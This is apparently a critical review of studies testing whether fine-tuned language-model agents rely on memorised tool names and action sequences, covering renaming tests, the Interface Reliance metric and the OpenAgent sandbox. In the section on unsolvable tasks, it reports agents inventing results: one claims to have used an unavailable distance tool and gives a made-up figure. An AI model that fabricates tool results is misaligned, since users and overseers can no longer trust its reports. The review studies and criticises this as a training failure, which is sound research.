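In one failure that Fu and colleagues print in detail, the task is to put a cool tomato in the microwave. With the original commands, Agent-FLAN goes to countertop 1 and enters "take tomato 1 from countertop 1", which works. In the changed game, the list has the words in the new order, but the agent still enters the old command, and the game replies "Nothing happens". The agent writes another thought, then enters the same command twice more.

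The paper presents this as an example of memorisation, but it is a narrow kind, a habit in how the agent words its actions. The agent has found the right object in the right place and is trying to do the right thing with it, but it gets the word order wrong. The example gives no reason to think that the agent chose the tomato by recalling a link from training. The agent is also not replaying a fixed sequence, since it tries to take the tomato at its second action in the changed game and at its fourth in the original.

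The repetition is also weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. Fu and colleagues argue that agents which stay in the same error "regardless of the observation" have merely memorised correct trajectories. But Shridhar and colleagues had already noticed that an agent which always picks its most probable action tends to repeat a failed command, because ALFWorld's reply doesn't explain what was wrong. They made their own agent consider alternative commands after a failure. Fu and colleagues' main scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so their agents were prone to the same problem. Memorisation may explain why the agent first entered the old command, but any mistake can start a loop. To separate the two causes, a tester could count how often the untrained control gets into loops, or run the fine-tuned agent again with some randomness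 in its choices.

### ALFWorld furniture in another game

Two further cases come from games that Agent-FLAN had not trained on. In ScienceWorld, the task is to measure the temperature of a metal fork and put the fork in a particular box depending on the result. According to the instructions, the fork is around the bedroom and the thermometer is in the kitchen. Agent-FLAN looks for the fork in the kitchen, reasoning that it might be in the drawer or on the countertop. It enters "go to drawer" and "go to countertop", checks what it is carrying, and eventually enters "task restart" repeatedly.

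Fu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation of ALFWorld. They write that the drawer, the countertop and the "go to" format do not exist in ScienceWorld. That claim is partly wrong. The example kitchen in Wang and colleagues' description of ScienceWorld has a counter with a drawer, and "go to" followed by a location is one of the game's standard commands, although the prompt in this test lists the shorter "go".

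The use of furniture as a destination does resemble ALFWorld, where an agent goes to a countertop to see what is on it. In ScienceWorld, an agent goes to another room. The word "countertop" also fits ALFWorld, since the ScienceWorld example has "counter". But most people keep forks in kitchen drawers, and a language model can predict this without training on either game, so the untrained control might have searched in the same places. The more basic mistake was ignoring the bedroom in the instructions, which could come from a general weakness in following instructions.

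AgentRefine also makes a mistake in this task. It enters "go bedroom" while in the kitchen, which has no door to the bedroom, and the game rejects the command. It then goes to the hallway, looks around, sees the open bedroom door and enters "go bedroom" again.

The other case is from Jericho, a collection of text adventures. The player is a prisoner who must get out of a cell on a spaceship. Agent-FLAN acts as if it has already left the cell and enters "go to cell", and the game replies that the player can't see any such thing. The agent then sensibly asks for the list of valid actions, but it keeps repeating the request until the episode ends. Little apart from the words "go to" connects this case with ALFWorld, so it is better evidence that the agent fails to use feedback than that it has memorised a particular environment.

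## Renaming the tools and counting calls to the old names

The ALFWorld rewordings covered one game and a few commands. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test in 16 environments and also counted how often agents kept using the old names, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### How the renaming works

The PIPE procedure puts a small program between the agent and the environment that replaces the action names in everything the agent reads, including later observations. When the agent uses a new name, the program translates it back, so the environment runs as before, with the same tasks, rules and rewards. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the action.

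Each environment gets two sets of new names. The first set uses synonyms. In ALFWorld, "go to" becomes "navigate to" and "take" becomes "grab", and several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the meaning and made the task neither easier nor harder. The second set uses meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. An agent can guess what "grab" does, but it needs the rest of the prompt to find out what z2 does.

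An agent can often work out which renamed tool to use from the rest of the prompt. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), an agent with specialised tools repaired 74.0% of broken software builds. It still repaired 73.5% when generic labels replaced the tool names, but masking the keywords in the tools' descriptions reduced this to 63.4%. Small models can be more sensitive to renaming. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that numbered names lowered the tool-calling accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 100% to 80%, although the descriptions stayed the same. Qwen 3 4B remained at 100%. Testers therefore need to compare any drop in a fine-tuned model's performance under meaningless names with the drop in the same model before fine-tuning.

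PIPE's program replaces a word wherever it occurs, so some of the explanation changes along with the name, which affects what the results mean. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the agent reads under the second set of replacements that it can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". It has to work out from such sentences that z1 means "get" and z2 means "inventory".

Some of the renamed items are labels in the agent's output rather than tools. Gu and colleagues took six environments from AgentBench, a collection of tests for language-model agents, and ten of the 14 in AgentGym, leaving out some that need online services. ALFWorld and WebShop are in both collections. They renamed 13 commands in the AgentGym version of ALFWorld. In the AgentBench version, they kept the commands and renamed only two output labels, THOUGHT to THINK and ACTION to MOVE.

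### Large falls, small falls and a fall without training

The most striking result was on AgentBench's WebShop, where an AgentLM model's reward fell from 61.2 to 4.44 when the tool names were replaced with synonyms and to 3.08 when they were replaced with symbols. The results list the model as 14B, but Zeng and colleagues released AgentLM only in 7B, 13B and 70B sizes, so it must be the 13B model.

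Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on AgentGym's trajectories and tested each model with and without this training. This is a closer comparison than the one for the ALFWorld rewordings. The table shows the scores out of 100 in two of the AgentGym environments.

| Agent | SciWorld, original | Synonyms | Symbols | WebShop, original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, untrained | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
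| Gemma3-4B, trained | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, untrained | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, trained | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

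In SciWorld, the trained agents lost between 21 and 31 points, averaged over the two sets of names, and the untrained ones lost between 4 and 7, so greater difficulty explains only a small part of the fall. In WebShop, three of the four trained agents lost less than 10 points, so AgentLM's collapse there is not typical of agents trained on the game. AgentLM is built on Llama 2, an older model, and had less than a tenth as many WebShop recordings to learn from as the AgentGym agents. Either difference could have contributed, as could the different prompts.

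GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was not fine-tuned on these trajectories, but its WebShop score fell from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and 7.3 with symbols. It never used an old name there, so memorised commands can't explain the drop. In SciWorld, its score rose from 62.4 to 75.3 with synonyms and 68.0 with symbols. The untrained Gemma3-4B also lost about half its WebShop score. Renaming can evidently help or harm an agent for reasons unrelated to the training under test.

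Renaming had little effect in some environments. Trained agents lost 4 to 8.5 points in TextCraft, about as much as untrained ones, and changed by less than 2 points in SQLGym, where the agent writes a database query. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean when there are few actions and many training trajectories, and rely on surface patterns when there are many actions and few trajectories. SciWorld, with 26 actions, and ALFWorld, with 13, fit this idea, but Weather, where the agent looks up forecasts and past measurements, does not. Weather has 19 actions and only 311 training trajectories, far fewer per action than SciWorld, yet trained agents almost never used its old names.

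A test on satellite images also found no effect. In *EO-Gym*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,642 trajectories in which an agent answers questions with specialised image tools. The fine-tuned model solved 65% of 1,436 test tasks at the first attempt with the original tool names and 66% with new ones, compared with 42% for the model before fine-tuning. The paper describes this as hard to reconcile with memorised tool names. However, the renaming changed only the first word of each name, and the agent saw only the tools relevant to its task. The result therefore rules out dependence on the exact names, but not on the rest of each name.

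### Do trained agents stay ahead after the renaming?

Gu and colleagues observe that trained agents often still do better than untrained ones under the new names. As a check, the table shows how many of the four models scored higher with training than without in each of eight AgentGym environments, first under the original names and then on the average of the two renamed tests.

| Environment | Test tasks | Trained ahead, original names | Trained ahead, new names |
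|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 200 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| WebShop | 200 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| SQLGym | 200 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Weather | 20 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wordle | 25 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Movie | 20 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4, one tie |
| Maze | 25 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4, one tie |

"Often" is fair, since trained agents are ahead in 17 of the 32 comparisons after the renaming. They were ahead in only 15 under the original names, and they stayed ahead in 13 of those. The two exceptions are both in Movie, a film database with only 20 test tasks. So renaming seldom eliminated a benefit of training, though it could shrink it a lot. In SciWorld, the average lead fell from 33.1 points to 12.7, or 38% of its original size, which is close to the share that remained after the ALFWorld rewordings. In WebShop, the agents kept 90% of their lead. As in the ALFWorld experiment,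 these results are inconsistent with the claim that such agents have learned only a memorised mapping.

The change in SQLGym has a different cause. Three trained agents overtook their untrained versions there, mostly because the untrained ones got worse. The only change was to the word "sql" at the start of a block of code, a convention that appears often in a language model's training data before it is fine-tuned as an agent. When the new word was "query", untrained Gemma3-4B used the old one an average of 6.9 times per task, and its score dropped from 9 to 1. An untrained control lacks the habits that agent fine-tuning would have produced, but it can still have many others from earlier training.

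In Maze and Wordle, training did harm that the renaming test doesn't measure. Untrained Qwen3-14B completed all the tasks in both games. After training on data that included 215 recordings of Maze and 955 of Wordle, it completed only 32% in each, even with the original names. Its Wordle score with synonyms was also 32%, so a tester who looked only at the trained agent would see a stable score and might conclude that the training had gone well. Imitating the recordings may have weakened the model's existing reasoning ability, but the experiment doesn't test this.

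The mixed results seem to have affected how Gu and colleagues describe their findings. In the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, they wrote that trained agents degrade sharply while others "remain largely stable". In the later conference version, they wrote that the sharp falls occur "in several environments" and that the other agents are "often more stable", which fits the scores better.

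### Agents that keep using the old command

In one printed failure, from ALFWorld, the agent has to inspect a CD under a desk lamp. It reasons that the CD is probably on the desk and enters "go to desk 1". It is told that "go to" is invalid and to use "navigate to" instead, but it then enters "go to drawer 1" and gets the same reply. In the other, from WebShop, an agent shopping for a dress shirt uses "click" on one option, is told to use "press", and then uses "click" again on a size.

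The error message and the list of valid actions here both contain the correct command, whereas the error message in the earlier ALFWorld experiment was "Nothing happens". The agents kept using the same verb but changed its object each time, so they weren't just copying their last line. This is much better evidence of a habit carried over from training, though the habit is in how the agents worded the command, since going to the desk was a sensible idea.

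The table gives the average number of old calls per task for the trained agents.

| Trained agent | ALFWorld, synonyms | Symbols | SciWorld, synonyms | Symbols | WebShop, synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 5.51 | 2.08 | 13.22 | 14.27 | 4.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.76 | 1.23 | 8.27 | 11.37 | 1.45 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.69 | 6.70 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 3.90 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

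Without training, none of these models averaged more than 0.02 old calls in ALFWorld, 0.15 in SciWorld or 0.43 in WebShop. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found a similar pattern with other tools. For one renamed tool, the paper's measure of old calls was 1.6 for the base model, 37.9 after 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 23.4 after 800.

Meaningless symbols caused more trouble than synonyms in SciWorld, but less in WebShop for Gemma3-4B. There, the model made 4.02 old calls per task and scored 50.6 with synonyms, compared with 0.09 old calls and a score of 75.0 with symbols. This may be because a sentence about pressing a button still leads the model to write "click", while a sentence about z2 is strange enough to break the pattern. Since symbols are not always the harder test, testers should use both.

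A stuck agent can call an old name at every remaining step, so longer tasks allow higher counts, and SciWorld's training trajectories are about four times as long as WebShop's. The share of all actions that use an old name would be easier to compare. Reporting what the agent does immediately after the first error message would also help distinguish a slip from a failure to adapt.

Scores can also fall when agents don't call the old names. Trained agents made no such calls in Movie, but Gemma3-4B's score there still fell from 60% to 45% with synonyms and to 25% with symbols (a difference of a few tasks out of 20). In an example from AgentBench's Database environment, an agent that has to find a medal total replies with the column heading "Total", then invents further questions from the user and answers to them. Gu and colleagues present this as a failure caused by the interface, but the agent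 used the new name, "Reply", correctly and went wrong by answering without ever querying the table.

### Measuring a preference when both names work

Old calls show a habit only when the old name fails. Gu and colleagues also measured which name agents choose if both are valid. The prompt lists every action under its original name and its synonym, and the two do exactly the same thing. For task k, let n_orig,k be the number of times the agent uses an original name and n_syn,k the number of times it uses a synonym. Interface Reliance (IR) over K tasks is

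IR = exp[ (1/K) Σₖ log( (n_orig,k + α) / (n_syn,k + α) ) ]

This is the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. The constant α, usually 1, keeps a ratio finite when the agent never uses the synonym. A mean of 1 indicates no preference on average, and a higher mean indicates a preference for the original names.

Suppose an agent uses the original names 9 times and the synonyms 0 times in one task, and the original names 4 times and the synonyms once in another. With α = 1, the ratios are 10/1 = 10 and 5/2 = 2.5, so IR = √(10 × 2.5) = 5.

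The geometric mean matters because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first. On BabyAI, a game of moving around a grid, GPT-3.5-turbo had many tasks with counts of (0, 1) and many with (20, 0). The ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their arithmetic mean is 10.75, nearly all of it due to the second task, while their geometric mean is 3.2. (The arithmetic means published for comparison appear to be upside down. For trained Gemma3-4B on SciWorld, the figure is 0.25 and IR is 7.69, but the arithmetic mean of positive numbers can't be lower than their geometric mean.)

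Agents may also prefer whichever name comes first in the prompt, so the researchers ran every test twice, once in each order. They describe combining the runs either by averaging the counts before calculating IR or by averaging the logarithms of the two results. If the counts for one task are (9, 0) in the first run and (1, 1) in the second, the first method gives an IR of 4 and the second gives 3.2. Anyone comparing values between studies therefore needs to know which method was used.

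Trained agents showed a clear preference in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

| Model | ALFWorld, untrained | ALFWorld, trained | SciWorld, untrained | SciWorld, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.99 | 4.37 | 0.88 | 7.69 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.99 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 3.94 |

The untrained values for SciWorld are all below 1, so these models preferred the synonyms before training. Each trained value should therefore be compared with the same model's untrained value rather than with 1. Gemma3-12B changed the most, by a factor of 19. A value above 1 can also occur without training on trajectories. In AgentBench's OperatingSystem environment, where the agent works through a Linux command line, GPT-3.5-turbo had an IR of 2.72 without such training, higher than AgentLM-13B's 1.38.

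With α = 1, the highest published value is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B on AgentBench's ALFWorld. The renamed items in that environment are the labels THOUGHT and ACTION, so the value describes the layout of the agent's output, not a fifteen-to-one preference for the old commands.

IR also depends on how much the agent writes. If an agent uses the old labels n times in a task and never uses the new ones, the ratio is (n + α)/α. For n = 14.5, this gives 30 when α is 0.5, 15.5 when it is 1 and 8.25 when it is 2. The published values for AgentLM-13B are 29.8, 15.5 and 8.3, so the agent hardly ever used the new labels, and the 15.5 mostly reflects how many labels it wrote in a typical task. An equally rigid agent that wrote only five labels would score 6 at α = 1. IR can compare agents in one environment at a fixed α, but a higher value in a longer game doesn't necessarily mean a stronger habit.

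### Why WebShop has no preference but a collapse

AgentLM-13B had an IR of 1.00 on WebShop, the environment where renaming cut its score by more than 90%. These two results appear to contradict each other.

However, they come from different conditions. The IR test keeps the original names in the prompt and accepts them. An agent could use both names equally often in that test and still make mistakes when the old names are removed, for instance because seeing "click" in the instructions helps it format the rest of the command correctly.

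An IR of 1 is also ambiguous. An agent gets this value if it has no preference, but also if it always uses the name listed first, because the two runs then cancel out. An agent that makes no recognisable call gets 1 too, since the ratio is then (0 + 1)/(0 + 1). Changing α makes no difference in any of these cases, so a value that stays at 1.00 doesn't distinguish between them, but the raw counts for each order would.

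The collapse may have little to do with the old names. GPT-5-mini lost two thirds of its score in the AgentGym version of WebShop without using any of them, and the program also makes replacements in the observations, which might alter the text of the shop's pages. A tester could rerun the renamed WebShop while also accepting the old names. If the score recovers, the agent was failing because it kept using them, but if it stays near 4, something else caused the collapse.

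### Reliance over eight epochs of training

Training usually makes several passes, called epochs, over the recordings, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight epochs and tested each checkpoint in AgentBench's Database and OperatingSystem environments.

In Database, the score with the original names rose early in training, while the scores with new names fell and IR rose. A developer watching only the score with the original names would have seen steady improvement. With more training, the scores with new names recovered, the gap narrowed and IR fell slightly. In OperatingSystem, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly with the meaningless symbols. The researchers take this as a sign that a shortcut is harder to overcome when names carry no meaning, but a recovery mainly with meaningless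 names seems to suggest the opposite.

There was no such recovery in SciWorld. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B on its trajectories for eight epochs, and throughout training both models scored well below their original level when the tools had new names. IR also stayed high, and was higher for Gemma3-4B at every value of α. More training therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem, even though it helped in Database.

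The agents in the main AgentGym comparison had trained for only one epoch, so these curves also affect how to read those results. If those agents followed the same course as the Database agent, the test came when their dependence was near its peak. The timing matters less for SciWorld, where the gap never closed.

Developers choosing a checkpoint should track the score under new names alongside the ordinary score. Two checkpoints with the same ordinary score can differ in how much they depend on the interface, so stopping at the first good score may select the more dependent one. IR is a useful supplement, but given its behaviour on WebShop, it shouldn't replace the score under new names. The names used to choose the checkpoint should also differ from those in the final test, because a developer who picks the best of eight checkpoints on one set of synonyms has already fitted the choice to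 that set.

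## Changing tools and feedback so that the old action is wrong

An agent could pass every renaming test while following a fixed routine, because a renamed action does the same thing as before. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv and colleagues made changes that cause the routine to give the wrong result, such as making a familiar tool do something else or stop working. They call this setting OpenAgent.

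### The sandbox and the agents

The researchers built a simulated information service about places in Beijing. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, and the test places differ from the training places, so an agent has to use the tools rather than answer from memory. Three of the twelve tools form a circle: one turns a name into coordinates, one turns coordinates into a phone number, and one turns a phone number into a name. To find the phone number of a named place, the agent has to look up its coordinates first. The other tools return districts, categories, distances and ticket prices. Each task takes one to six steps.

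Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, one by supervised fine-tuning for 800 steps and the other by reinforcement learning for 280 steps. The reward gave a weight of 0.8 to the right answer and 0.2 to the right format. They trained on 6,050 samples and tested on 880, and kept every test variation out of the training data.

The table shows each model's accuracy in percent at the end of training and, in brackets, the share of its score on the unchanged test that it kept. The scores on the unchanged test were calculated from the published scores and ratios. Most rows average three versions of a test, one altering the distance tool, one the coordinates tool and one the adult ticket tool.

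| Change | Untrained model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Description forbids the familiar use | 20.8 (71%) | 49.8 (61%) | 68.7 (75%) |
| Random tool name | 22.4 (76%) | 65.2 (79%) | 86.0 (94%) |
| New calculation rule | 29.2 (100%) | 72.7 (88%) | 92.4 (101%) |
| Reversed dependence between tools | 20.2 (69%) | 39.7 (48%) | 43.6 (48%) |
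| Error message | 22.2 (76%) | 55.3 (67%) | 67.7 (74%) |
| Empty reply | 19.8 (67%) | 55.2 (67%) | 62.5 (68%) |
| Message naming another tool | 23.1 (79%) | 57.3 (70%) | 89.1 (98%) |
| Message giving a new parameter value | 29.5 (101%) | 57.6 (70%) | 83.7 (92%) |

These averages understate the drop in accuracy on tasks that use the altered tool, because many of the 880 tasks never use it. About 28% of the tasks concern distances. When the distance tool returned an error, the supervised agent's accuracy fell 23.5 points, from 82.3% to 58.8%. If the change affected only the distance tasks, the agent stopped solving at least 83% of them.

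### Changes to the tools

In the first test, a familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now rules out the old use, and a new tool does that job. For example, the adult ticket tool now calculates only a service fee, while "fetch_grownup_price_using_name" returns the ticket price. The published measure of calls to the old tool averaged 3.7 for the untrained model, 17.7 for the supervised agent and 3.8 for the reinforcement-learning agent. Reinforcement learning therefore did not make the agent more likely to use the forbidden tool, but the agent's accuracy still fell by 23 points. For two of the three tools, it also made fewer calls per task than usual, so it may have skipped the step. The old-call figures from this paper in the previous section also come from this test.

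A call to the old tool doesn't always mean that the agent ignored the description. In one printed failure, the distance tool returns only the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, according to its description. The agent mentions this, but it has no locations for the two places in the question, so it calls the tool anyway and answers with the result. The agent reasoned poorly, but it had evidently read the new text.

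Another test replaces a tool's name with a random one such as "Tool_a2fb" and leaves the description alone. Here Lv and colleagues report the tool error rate,

TER = N_error / N_total

where N_error is the number of invalid calls and N_total the number of all calls. The rate averaged 7.3% for the supervised agent, compared with well under 1% on the unchanged tasks. The paper's ratios make this look dramatic (74 times the original rate for the distance tool), but only because the agent had made almost no invalid calls before. The untrained model's error rate with random names was 19.2%. The supervised agent also kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy than the untrained model, so random names are weak evidence of memorisation here. Much smaller changes could do as much damage. For the adult ticket tool, changing "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name" lowered the supervised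 agent's accuracy to 66.9%, and the random name lowered it to 66.8%.

The third test changes the calculation rule. The adult ticket tool returned half the original price in training, but in the test it is described as returning a tenth. The supervised agent's accuracy fell to 68.9%, while the untrained model lost little accuracy and the reinforcement-learning agent lost none. A similar change to child tickets, from a fifth to a tenth, reduced the supervised agent's accuracy less, to 76.5%.

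The printed example of a failure is harder to interpret than these scores. The tool returns a discounted price of 18.8, and the agent correctly writes that the factor is now 0.1 and that it must divide by it. It then gives the result as 94.0, with the correct figure, 188, in brackets. Lv and colleagues say that the agent went back to the old factor of 0.5, but that would give 37.6. Dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training, gives 94. The agent may have recalled another tool's factor from training, or it may have made an arithmetic error.

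Reversing the dependence between the tools did the most harm. For example, a tool that turned a phone number into a name is replaced by one that turns a name into a phone number. If all three links in the circle are reversed, the agent has to go through the coordinates to get from a phone number to a name, which used to take one step. Both trained agents lost more than half of their accuracy, while the untrained model lost 31%. Lv and colleagues found that the agents often acted as if the old order still held, although the documentation gave the new one.

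Earlier in training, the supervised agent did even worse on this test. It scored 16.9% after 200 steps, 13.4% after 400 and 15.1% after 600, all below the score of the model it started from. Greater difficulty can't explain this, because the untrained model faced the same tasks. These low scores are the clearest sign in the study that fine-tuning taught the agent something that hurt its performance. The rise to 39.7% at 800 steps is hard to explain, since the agent's scores on the other tests barely changed between 600 and 800.

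### Changes to the replies

When only the format of the replies changed, from structured data to plain text, the agents scored almost the same as before. The supervised agent scored 82.2% and the reinforcement-learning agent 90.5%.

In the error test, the usual tool returns a message that it is unavailable, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool on its list. In the empty-reply test, the tool returns nothing, without warning. All three models kept about two thirds of their accuracy after an empty reply, so this test gives little evidence that either kind of training caused the drop.

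Two further tests include the solution in the tool's reply. In one, the reply says that the tool is unavailable and names another to use instead. In the other, it says that a parameter has changed, for example that the distance tool now "Requires mode=3". The supervised agent benefited little from this help, scoring 57.3% when the reply named another tool, compared with 55.3% after a plain error. The reinforcement-learning agent rose from 67.7% to 89.1%, the same as its average when both tools were listed and the usual one still worked.

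For these tests, Lv and colleagues measure how quickly an agent changes course with the Active Exploration Score,

AES = e^−(n_old − 1)

where n_old counts the invalid attempts. An agent that stops after one failed attempt scores 1, after two 0.37 and after three 0.14. Taken literally, this would also give full marks to an agent that tries the tool once and then invents a result.

The published scores can't follow from this formula alone. When the distance tool required a new mode, the supervised agent averaged 0.0000. By this formula, it would have needed more than ten failed attempts in every task to score that low, but it averaged only 2.9 calls per task. Perhaps a task counted as zero if the agent never made the corrected call.

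| Reply | Untrained model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Message naming another tool | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Message giving a new value | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

If the scores measure how often an agent adapts promptly, supervised fine-tuning suppressed the original model's ability to do so. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability when the message contained instructions, but only partly when the agent had to find the alternative itself.

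A high exploration score doesn't guarantee a right answer. With the distance tool's new mode, the reinforcement-learning agent had a perfect exploration score of 1.00, but its accuracy was only 68.5%, down from 78.5% at training step 160. Neither measure shows what went wrong after the agent stopped using the old value.

### Tasks that cannot be solved

In the last kind of test, the right action is to refuse, because either the question lacks necessary information or a required tool fails and has no substitute. Lv and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the agent had refused.

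After a fatal tool error, the untrained model refused in 12.2% of cases, while the supervised agent refused in at most 0.3% at any checkpoint. In one example, the distance tool was unavailable, but the supervised agent wrote that it had used the tool and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement-learning agent also refused too rarely, but it usually noticed the problem. In one case it acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then assumed "for the sake of this exercise" that the distance was about 10,000 metres. In another it correctly said that the distance couldn't be calculated.

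Neither agent had any reason to learn to refuse, because the recordings contained no refusals and the reward was designed as if every task had an answer. An agent can fail in this way without having memorised a link to a particular tool. It could read every reply carefully and still have learned that it must always give an answer.

### Robustness as training went on

Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues. Their absolute scores mostly show the opposite.

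| Training | Unchanged | Forbidden use | Random name | Reversed dependence | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 200 steps | 65.6 | 34.7 | 48.6 | 16.9 | 43.9 |
| Supervised, 400 steps | 80.8 | 47.1 | 58.2 | 13.4 | 54.9 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82.3 | 49.8 | 65.2 | 39.7 | 55.2 |
| Reinforcement, 40 steps | 54.0 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement, 160 steps | 81.8 | 66.0 | 74.7 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
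| Reinforcement, 280 steps | 91.4 | 68.7 | 86.0 | 43.6 | 62.5 |

The claim fits some of the relative scores. In the test with the forbidden use, the reinforcement-learning agent's accuracy on the changed tasks was 89% of its accuracy on the unchanged ones after 40 steps, but only 75% after 280. It had improved on both, but more on the unchanged tasks. For the supervised agent, the share rose from 53% after 200 steps to 61% after 800. With the new calculation rule for adult tickets, the supervised agent's accuracy did fall, from 72.8% to 68.9%.

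The checkpoints also allow a fairer comparison of the two training methods. After 160 steps of reinforcement learning, the agent scored 81.8% on the unchanged tasks, almost the same as the finished supervised agent. It was 16 points ahead of the supervised agent on the forbidden use, 10 on random names, 20 when a message named another tool and 5 on the reversed dependence, but 2 points behind on empty replies. So most of its advantage on the changed tasks doesn't come from a higher score on the unchanged ones.

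The advantage also disappears when the user's question is surrounded by long, irrelevant text. On these questions, the same reinforcement-learning checkpoint scored 55.7% and the supervised agent 75.2%. Reinforcement learning still reached only 61.0% by the end of training. The added text doesn't change the question's meaning, so the agent that adapted better to its tools was worse at picking out the question.

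The two training runs also differed in learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters. It was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. Smaller changes to the model could preserve more of its original abilities, so the results don't isolate the effect of learning from reward. The general pattern held in one check, when Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both agents.

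### Does the supervised agent ignore its observations?

Lv and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning produces something close to an open-loop policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) strictly defines such a policy as one that depends only on the first observation o₀, written π(aₜ | o₀). Clean recordings could encourage this, because every tool call in them works and no reply gives the expert a reason to change plans.

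The agent can't have ignored the replies, because it solved 82% of the tasks, and many tasks require copying a random name or a set of coordinates from one reply into the next call. It is more plausible that the agent takes values from the replies but follows a learned order of tools, whether or not the last call worked.

The empty-reply test supports this weaker version. The supervised agent averaged 1.2 on the published measure of calls to the spare tool when both tools worked, and still averaged 1.2 when the usual tool returned nothing. Its total number of calls per task hardly changed either. The measure rose from 5.0 to 6.7 for the reinforcement-learning agent and from 7.4 to 8.5 for the untrained model.

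The printed examples are less convincing. In one, the supervised agent learns that it should use a different tool, uses it and gives the right district. In another, it misunderstands the reply rather than ignoring it. It reads that the distance tool now requires mode 3, takes this to mean that one of the two points has become a "sub-point", and looks up a phone number.

The open-loop account also cannot explain the failures that both agents share. In the reversed-dependence test, the tool descriptions give the new order, so the agent could plan correctly before it receives any reply. The reinforcement-learning agent responds well to messages about its tools but still fails this test. It seems to have trouble planning from new documentation, which a test that changes only the feedback would not detect. On unsolvable tasks, it reads the feedback but disregards what it implies.

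### Repeating the same search

A fixed order of actions should also be visible when an agent searches for something. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, had agents look for objects in simulated households, with a different room layout and target location in each run. They measured the entropy of the actions over all runs,

H = − Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of actions that were action a. A low value means that a few actions account for most of the behaviour. They also divided the number of distinct action sequences by the total number of sequences.

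GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, had an entropy of 1.94 and a distinct-sequence ratio of 0.21, so 100 runs would contain 21 different sequences. With the researchers' method, which tracks where the object is likely to be, the figures were 3.11 and 0.5. The researchers report that the repetition persisted after supervised fine-tuning. In rooms similar to the training rooms but with the objects in different places, 84.5% of the fine-tuned agent's search sequences resembled ones from training.

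"Resembled" is a loose criterion. A sequence counted as a repeat if it covered at least a third of a training sequence, ignoring the numbers that distinguish one cabinet from another. Bae and colleagues also point out that more than half of the failures involved such repeats. But we would expect that even if repetition did no harm, because 84.5% of all searches count as repeats.

Repetition can also be sensible. Someone looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen might always try the cabinets before the countertop. GPT-4o-mini had no household fine-tuning in this experiment, so its low variety can't come from memorised household recordings. An open-loop agent would be distinguishable because it keeps searching after the object has come into view.

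### Seeing something and not using it

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured how often agents in ALFWorld neglect what they observe. In their example, an agent sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and goes to search a drawer. Agents neglected an observation in 77% of failed runs after supervised fine-tuning and 70% after reinforcement learning, but in only 20% when they had been prompted without training. In successful runs, the figures were 7%, 7% and 10% respectively.

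Neglected observations can make up a larger share of failures just because training removes other kinds of failure, so these figures don't prove that the trained agents neglect more observations overall. But they are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally fixes the problem. Reinforcement learning's advantage in Lv and colleagues' sandbox may depend on replies that state plainly what to do next.

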